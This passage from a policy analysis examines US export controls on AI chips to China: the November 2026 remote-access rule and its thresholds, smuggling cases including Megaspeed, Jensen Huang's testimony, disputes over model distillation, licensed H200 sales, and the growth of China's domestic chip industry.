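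BIS now says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. In its view, the 2023 control already applied if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power. According to WilmerHale, BIS wants companies that violated this control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable".

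BIS has a reasonable argument about a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, because the operator is close to buying chips on that customer's behalf. But the agency did not publish the 50% test until November 2026. Its earlier *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, dealt with exports to Chinese-owned companies, and a company that rents time on someone else's chips is not obviously receiving an export.

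### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and BIS announced it in a press release dated 15 November. It took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. Its main provision covers advanced chips sent to foreign data centres. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The 2023 controls on purchases apply to the same companies.

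The limit applies to the data centre, so its operator must add up what all its Chinese-owned customers receive. Sites are counted together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including over digital connections. BIS will review applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

A company supplying chips to a data centre must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of its customers. Under the export rules, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing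 Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having a foreign partner rent the chips and hand over the finished model.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre first serves Japanese customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips.

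Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue, and applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The deadline falls more than five weeks after the trade truce is due to end, so the two governments will decide on the truce before they know how many licences BIS will grant.

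One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users of shops and social media. The system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting chips abroad to recommend products, but it may not use the same arrangement to train a chatbot.

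The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. BIS considers the quality of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, according to The National Law Review, and it can add other countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence if the supplier reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, but both must obey the limit on serving Chinese customers.

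These examples use H100s, with a TPP of about 15,800 each:

| Arrangement | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| A Japanese data centre provides 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | Licence needed: about 15.8 million aggregate TPP |
| Three linked Japanese data centres provide 300 H100s each to Chinese companies | Licence needed: about 14.2 million together |
| A large Japanese data centre provides 500 H100s to Chinese companies and thousands to others | Below the threshold, at about 7.9 million |
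| A small Japanese data centre provides 500 H100s to one Chinese company, which uses most of its capacity | Below the threshold, but the 2023 control applies on BIS's reading |
| A Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Japan only to recommend products | Exempt, if the exporter reports it |
| A Malaysian company imports 100 H100s for Malaysian customers | Licence needed because of the destination |

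### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into tiers and set licensing terms for each. That rule let a customer import chips with an aggregate TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence. The new threshold is less than half as high, but it limits the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies, whereas the old one limited annual shipments to a customer. The rescission loosens the rules for buyers in most of the world, but the November rule is stricter for data centres with Chinese customers than anything BIS had enforced before.

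BIS also dropped the control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a control it had introduced in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS kept the rule that brings foreign-made advanced chips under American jurisdiction worldwide if they depend on American technology. Without that rule, the new licences would have little force, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

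### What 758 H100s can do

According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

Developers rarely get more than part of a chip's rated speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform

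758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that speed, the time needed depends on the size of the training run:

- 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about what DeepSeek-R1 took: five months
- 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk: a little over a year
- 10²⁶ operations: more than ten years

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains mostly with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, could roughly halve them. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still take about five years, and the model would be far out of date by then, so a Chinese company cannot train a model of that size at a single data centre that stays below the threshold. It can train one comparable to the best Chinese model of January 2025. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 had only about 2.7 times the threshold's computing power.

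The limit has much less effect on running models. Running a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If memory speed holds the chips to a tenth of their rated performance, 758 H100s can still produce about 32 billion tokens a day, or 32 million replies of a thousand tokens. This is enough for a sizeable commercial service or for many AI agents working on software.

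A Chinese company could also rent from several unlinked providers, since the rule does not combine what one customer receives from separate data centres. This would help the company serve users in different regions or run many small experiments. It would help much less with a single large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights. Providers that connected their sites closely enough for this would probably become "linked", and BIS would then count them together. Enforcement would still be difficult, because each provider sees only its own share of the customer's work.

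National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. American officials can monitor those sites more easily than foreign ones, but a Chinese developer training a model in Virginia would get the same computing power as in Johor.

### BIS's authority over a service

BIS bases the November rule on its power over transfers within a foreign country, and treats a data centre's decision to serve a new customer as a transfer. Supporters can point out that export rules have long restricted what a buyer does with American equipment after delivery. For example, an ordinary machine tool can require a licence if its owner starts using it to make missiles. The objection is that the chips in a rented data centre neither move nor change hands, and the Chinese customer receives only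 the results of a calculation.

WilmerHale questioned BIS's authority partly because BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. That request suggests that the agency once doubted it could act alone. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The chip bill that congressional leaders want to attach to the defence package also limits remote access, so passing it could settle much of the question about BIS's authority.

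A court may not consider this doubt for years. The law that shields BIS from ordinary legal challenges over the Affiliates Rule also covers this rule, so a company might first raise the issue when fighting a penalty. Most data centres are unlikely to risk one. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS warns that those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". An operator that loses access to new Nvidia chips could lose its business, whether or not the rule is valid.

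### How many chips smugglers bring in

Rented chips stay outside China, where BIS can at least ask the data centre's owner who uses them, but it can't do this with chips smuggled into China. Smuggling usually starts when a company in a third country buys servers that it says are for its own use. Someone then sends them to China with false paperwork.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers relied largely on press reports and other public evidence, and they had to judge how much smuggling had left no evidence. The median is about a sixth of the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026.

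In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales that April. It based the report on contracts, company filings and interviews, and gave a price of about $490,000 for a server with eight B200s. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, with the combined TPP of about 37,000 H100s. At that rate, about 65,000 chips would reach China in a year, which is within the think tank's estimated range for 2024 but below its median.

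Both estimates are more than a year old. They predate the approval of H200 sales, which gave Chinese buyers a legal alternative, and the November rule, which may make smuggling more attractive to companies that lose rented capacity. The criminal cases provide firmer evidence, though only about trade that investigators discovered:

| Announced | Case | Scale | Legal position when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
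| February 2025 | Singapore: three men accused of misleading suppliers about the final users of servers | Servers worth about $390 million | Fraud charges |
| November 2025 | Florida: four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand | About 400 A100s exported | Indictment |
| December 2025 | Texas: a smuggling network dealing in H100s and H200s | At least $160 million in exports and attempted exports | Guilty pleas from one company and its owner; charges against two other men |
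| March 2026 | New York: three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder | Sales of $2.5 billion to a Southeast Asian company; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | Indictment |

The Texas pleas established in court that people had smuggled advanced Nvidia chips for profit. The larger New York case still rests on allegations, and prosecutors have not claimed that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. But if they prove their account of the spring of 2025, one network moved in a few weeks half the amount that the *Financial Times* attributed to the whole trade over three months. The newspaper gave its figure as a minimum, and such proof would suggest that the true total may have been higher.

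The Texas prosecutors announced their case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. They described the chips in the case, the H200 and one other model, as a danger to national security. A jury or a foreign government might wonder why the same chip is dangerous when sold without a licence. The two decisions are not strictly contradictory, because licensing lets Washington see sales and refuse particular buyers.

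### Megaspeed

The most politically important smuggling inquiry, into the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, has led to no publicly known charges. Bessent confronted Lutnick over the company. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

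Investigators suspect that Megaspeed passed chips on to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told the hearing on 3 December that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up" in a data-centre project in Shanghai, according to Hendrix. She also cited reports that Commerce had silenced investigators looking into the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is investigating internally.

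No public finding has settled the matter. When BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November, it cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never redirected restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

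The case depends largely on where the chips went. If Megaspeed kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it could argue that it followed the rules as most people understood them before November 2026. Sending them to China without a licence would be smuggling.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, said the listing would have "zero effect" because BIS had not extended it to foreign-made products, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). That appears too strong for advanced AI chips, because a separate BIS rule covers foreign-made ones worldwide, and since November anyone sending them to a company such as Megaspeed in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand has needed a licence anyway. His criticism is stronger for foreign-made components outside those rules. The delay is a larger weakness, because other suppliers had no Entity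 List notice to stop selling to Megaspeed until 17 months after Nvidia had stopped.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and testimony

In early November, during the inquiry, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. On 5 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for Jensen Huang to appear at a closed briefing, according to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Nvidia's board opened an investigation three days later and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026) reports that he admitted to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

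Huang resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump lobbied for his return. Huang denies that the president pressured the board, but Trump told CNBC that its members were easy to convince once Nvidia's share price began to fall.

American officials say Alice Huang had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Beijing calls the allegations "baseless". Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy and that the FBI was investigating, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, never gave her confidential information and never received a government warning about her.

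He appeared before leaders of two House committees on 1 December, as planned, and answered questions under oath in private. Until the committees publish the transcript, the public has only his prepared remarks and what lawmakers said afterwards. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Huang had acknowledged three things, according to WXXI News:

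- Some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. He did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's.
- He had left his phone and other devices in a room with Alice Huang, though he had no reason to think anyone had tampered with them.
- The White House had advised him about testifying and urged him to be "thoughtful".

The committees also learned that Huang had regularly deleted messages, including some with Trump. He said he would now keep them.

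In his prepared remarks, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Two days later he told senators he had not believed the company was diverting chips, but that recent reports raised further questions. He also conceded publicly that people were smuggling Nvidia equipment. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) contrasts his House testimony with his earlier certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips.

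Huang's admissions about smuggling weaken Nvidia's earlier argument that export controls were already working. They do not show that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, which he denies, and the affair alone is not evidence of where Megaspeed's chips went. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position and a board committee on export controls. It also says it will require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Chinese regulators feared such tracking in 2025.

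### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that lacks chips can avoid some of the work of training by using a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The developer sends questions to the stronger model (the "teacher"), collects its answers and removes the poor ones. It then adjusts the weights of its own model (the "student") to make similar answers more likely.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described a fuller version in 2015. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, training reduces

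L = −Σ p log q,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This shows the student which alternatives the teacher considered nearly as good. A company that sells access to its model usually reveals little or nothing of these probabilities, so an outside customer has to learn mostly from the finished text.

A model can still learn a great deal from another model's text alone. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of these, based on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical, but that going beyond existing abilities might still need stronger base models and more large-scale training.

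DeepSeek was copying its own model in that experiment, whereas the dispute concerns companies that use another company's model in violation of its terms. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

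The White House made the accusation official in April in a memorandum to government departments. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in it that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies and consider ways to hold those responsible accountable.

China's embassy in Washington rejected the charge and objected to what it called unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek had given a narrower answer in 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by OpenAI's models. Another defence is that distillation is a standard technique and that American laboratories trained their own models on other people's writing,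 often without permission. That criticism is fair, but it does not excuse fraudulent accounts if Anthropic's description is accurate.

Outsiders cannot easily check that description, because Anthropic identified the companies from account data that only it and its partners hold. Anthropic also competes with all three companies. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek had far fewer than MiniMax, 150,000 compared with 13 million, but that is nearly a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek had used to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models.

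Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on this scale also takes advanced chips. The arithmetic supports only part of this. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and one developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on all of them, the training would take about 2 × 10²² operations, at six operations per weight per token. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could do this in about 18 hours. Chip controls barely limit this step, but they matter more for the base model, which took 6 × 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example, and for the trial-and-error training that often follows distillation. Distillation therefore helps a developer with a good base model stay close behind the leaders, but it cannot replace the computing power needed to build one.

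### Limits on who may use American models

American companies have restricted Chinese access to their models mainly through their own terms of service. OpenAI began blocking connections from China to its developer service in July 2024. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies more than 50% owned by entities in China or other unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. The Affiliates Rule similarly covers subsidiaries based on who owns them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, but gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their systems first.

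Restricted release also makes large-scale distillation harder, because a small group of known users is much easier to watch than millions of subscribers. But a company that wants customers cannot restrict every model, and once it publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B, anyone can download them. The weights control that BIS rescinded in November would not have stopped distillation, because it did not cover a model's answers.

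No public evidence shows that either government raised distillation or access to models in the trade talks or the AI dialogue. Neither subject appears in the accounts both sides published in September or in Bessent's list of topics for later sessions. Washington made its complaint in a memorandum to its own departments three weeks before Trump went to Beijing, and China replied through its embassy. The two governments could discuss these subjects through the AI incident channel they agreed on in September, but neither has said whether a stolen model would count as an incident.

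## Whether denial holds China back or speeds up its own chip industry

Chinese companies rent, smuggle and copy because they cannot buy enough good chips at home. Supporters of denial expect this shortage to keep China behind, while supporters of licensed sales expect it to give Huawei the customers it needs to catch up. Events since August 2025 have partly tested both claims, because Washington twice allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China, and both times Beijing kept most of the chips out.

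### The terms of sale

American officials had described the return of the H20 as part of a bargain over magnets, and Washington soon added a financial condition. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025).

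On 8 December 2025 Trump offered similar terms for two stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, this time for 25%, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' briefings. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the licensing terms in January. In the bureau's press release, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review if an application meets these main conditions:

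- **Performance:** The chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- **American supply:** The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from American needs.
- **Volume:** The aggregate TPP of the model's exports to China and Macau stays within 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same model that American customers have received since its launch.
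- **Testing:** Before export, an independent American laboratory checks a sample from each shipment against the stated specifications.
- **Users:** No military user will receive the chips or use them remotely, and the exporter lists the remote users it expects from China and several other countries.

BIS set the performance ceilings just above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The volume cap applies to each model separately, so if American customers had received two million H200s, Nvidia could send one million to China. Now that Americans mostly buy newer chips, the H200's cap will grow slowly. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, but a cap on each model does not account for either country's total.

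### The legal objection to charging for a licence

The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it rose with the value of the cargo and did not match the port services that exporters used. A 15% share of revenue also rises with the value of the sale and is unrelated to BIS's cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits fees in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application.

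The administration could argue that the payment is not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it, but this defence is weak if the company could not get a licence without paying.

For the H200, Washington collects the money through an import tariff, which is a safer method. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the United States charges 25% when they enter the country on their way to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The chips have to pass through the United States because those sent to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

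The Constitution allows import tariffs, so critics have to argue that this one is in effect an export tax. They have some grounds, because the tariff exempts chips for American data centres and falls largely on chips about to be exported. No court is known to have ruled on either charge. Nvidia would be the obvious plaintiff, but it wanted to make the sales.

### How the chips compare

The figures below come from the manufacturers. Nvidia's best chips are now the Rubin family, two generations ahead of the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

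| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | Early 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | November 2023 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8 | March 2024 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 22 | January 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 | June 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 | September 2025 |

Rubin's TPP here is based on the speed Nvidia lists for training. The higher speed Nvidia advertises for running models would give a TPP of about 200,000. Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR, has a lower TPP than the 910C, which joins two processors in one package. Huawei claims that its Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, has nearly three times the performance of an H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The claim is plausible for arithmetic speed,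 but the 950PR has less than half the H20's memory bandwidth.

A hundred thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 1.58 billion and a combined memory bandwidth of 480,000 terabytes per second. The number of other chips needed to match them depends on which of the two a buyer cares about:

| Chip | Number needed to match the TPP | Number needed to match the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 667,000 | 120,000 |
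| Ascend 910C | 132,000 | 150,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 198,000 | 300,000 |

The H20 is better at running models than its TPP would indicate. To generate each token for a single user, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory once. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H200 can read about 69 times a second, an H20 57 times and a 950PR 23 times. The H20 is therefore almost as fast as the H200 at this task, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. Arithmetic speed matters more in a busy data centre, where each reading of the weights serves many users.

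For training, the TPP comparison understates the H200's advantage over the H20. The 667,000 H20s would draw about 270 megawatts at full power, compared with 70 for the H200s, and they would spend more of their time exchanging data. Matching the H200s would take fewer Huawei chips than H20s, but Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Zhipu's reported use of Huawei chips suggests that such problems can be overcome.

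### What Chinese companies bought

The H20 sold poorly after its return. Beijing told three agencies, including the internet regulator that had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, to find ways to move companies off the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. The government also required data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, a software company.

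In January 2026 TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026) predicted that China's cloud companies would actively buy Nvidia's H200 chip. By 11 May Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-owned companies, and the Commerce Department had approved about a quarter of them, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba got permission to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all they asked for.

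Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that shipments of these chips had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The same month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models. Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 in total, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. The delay led Nvidia to write off $400 million of excess H200 stock in the first half of the year, The Korea Times reports.

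Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. According to The Straits Times, Bessent attributed the "paucity" of orders to Chinese efforts to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind".

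Chinese companies still seemed to want American hardware, even though they had ordered few of the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. CNA's sources said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American limits, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

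The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips may be unreliable, because it comes from two unnamed people and does not fit Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's H200 sales to China over two quarters came to less than $3.5 billion. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have received less than $6,000 for each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high.

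### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' market share show the same trend but different levels, partly because they measure different things. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts their share of high-end AI chips at nearly 90% this year, while the firm's better-known figure of nearly 80% covers AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* adds estimates by the investment bank Bernstein, and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports a 2025 count by the research firm IDC.

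| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in The Korea Times | AI servers | Foreign suppliers 34% | Foreign suppliers 21% |
| TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | High-end AI chips | Chinese suppliers 45% | Chinese suppliers nearly 90% |
| Bernstein, in Tom's Hardware | AI chips | Nvidia 40% | Nvidia 8% |
| IDC, in The Decoder | AI cards shipped | Chinese suppliers 41%, Nvidia 55% | – |

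Chinese suppliers could take over nearly all of China's AI chip market while their customers still ran short, because the market itself could shrink. IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, including 1.65 million from Chinese companies. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, which would bring IDC's count for Chinese companies to about 3 million. If those cards made up 90% of the market, the total would be about 3.4 million, fewer than in 2025. This is only a rough illustration because it combines figures from two firms that use different definitions.

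DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million high-end chips for cloud data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, and that Huawei will take more than half of the domestic market. The chips' combined TPP would equal that of about 1.6 million H200s if they all matched the 910C, or about 1.1 million if they all matched the 950PR. If the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington had approved by May were all H200s, they would have added between half and four-fifths to the processing power Chinese suppliers are expected to ship in the year.

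### Memory and manufacturing tools

DIGITIMES names three constraints on Chinese suppliers: low yields in advanced manufacturing, an unstable supply of high-bandwidth memory and the dominance of Nvidia's CUDA software. Yield is the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, so a factory that raised its yield from 30% to 60% would double its output of working chips without buying another machine.

China's yields are low partly because it lacks some tools. Chipmakers print circuits onto wafers with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints its finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. The Match Act would also make it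 harder for China to buy the most capable of those older machines.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit China's AI computing power more than SMIC's processor output does, because a processor without enough memory cannot run a large model. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese suppliers have drawn on stockpiles since then, while Huawei and the Chinese memory maker CXMT develop substitutes.

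Officials and analysts have misjudged Huawei's supply before. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counted about 812,000 shipped. The two figures may cover different products. Huawei also had a stock of processors that TSMC had made for it through intermediaries. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that there were more than 2 million of them. If Huawei's 2025 shipments relied heavily on that stock, they are weak evidence of how much Chinese factories can produce once it runs out.

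### Did the bans create the market?

Nvidia blames US export controls for the rise of its Chinese competitors. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying in December 2025 that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors". In May 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to adapt their software to weaker chips, and gave Huawei customers who would find the faults in its products.

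Others reply that Beijing had chosen self-reliance long before. China set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the following year it published its Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed to make the country far less dependent on foreign components. Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip in 2019. According to Eastland, Beijing was considering chip incentives worth up to $70 billion in the same week that Trump approved H200 sales to China.

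The sequence of events partly supports both sides. By Huang's account, Nvidia still held nearly the whole market seven years after China created its fund, so industrial policy alone had not shifted buyers to domestic chips. But domestic suppliers gained most quickly after Washington had loosened its controls. In December 2025 TrendForce expected them to take about half the high-end market in 2026, and by August it expected nearly 90%. Beijing's limits on imports explain that revision better than any new American ban on chip sales, because between the two forecasts BIS had opened the way for a much better chip than the H20.

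Most likely, American controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers that Beijing's policy had not, and Beijing itself now keeps those customers buying domestic chips. The sudden halt in H20 sales in April 2025 probably strengthened Beijing's resolve. If this account is right, selling older American chips can no longer do much to weaken Huawei in China, which was one of the main reasons for licensing them.

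A ban on the H200 would now also have less effect than its supporters expect. Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips, but Beijing reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000. By the same TPP calculation as before, losing those would deprive China of computing power equal to between an eighth and a fifth of its domestic output for 2026. That loss would matter, particularly for training, but it would be much smaller than if Beijing had planned to admit all the approved chips.

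The earlier controls have reduced China's access to computing power. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Nvidia also dominates the training of the most advanced models, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese companies seem to have shifted most to domestic chips for running models, where Beijing has pressed them hardest and weaker chips are more often good enough.

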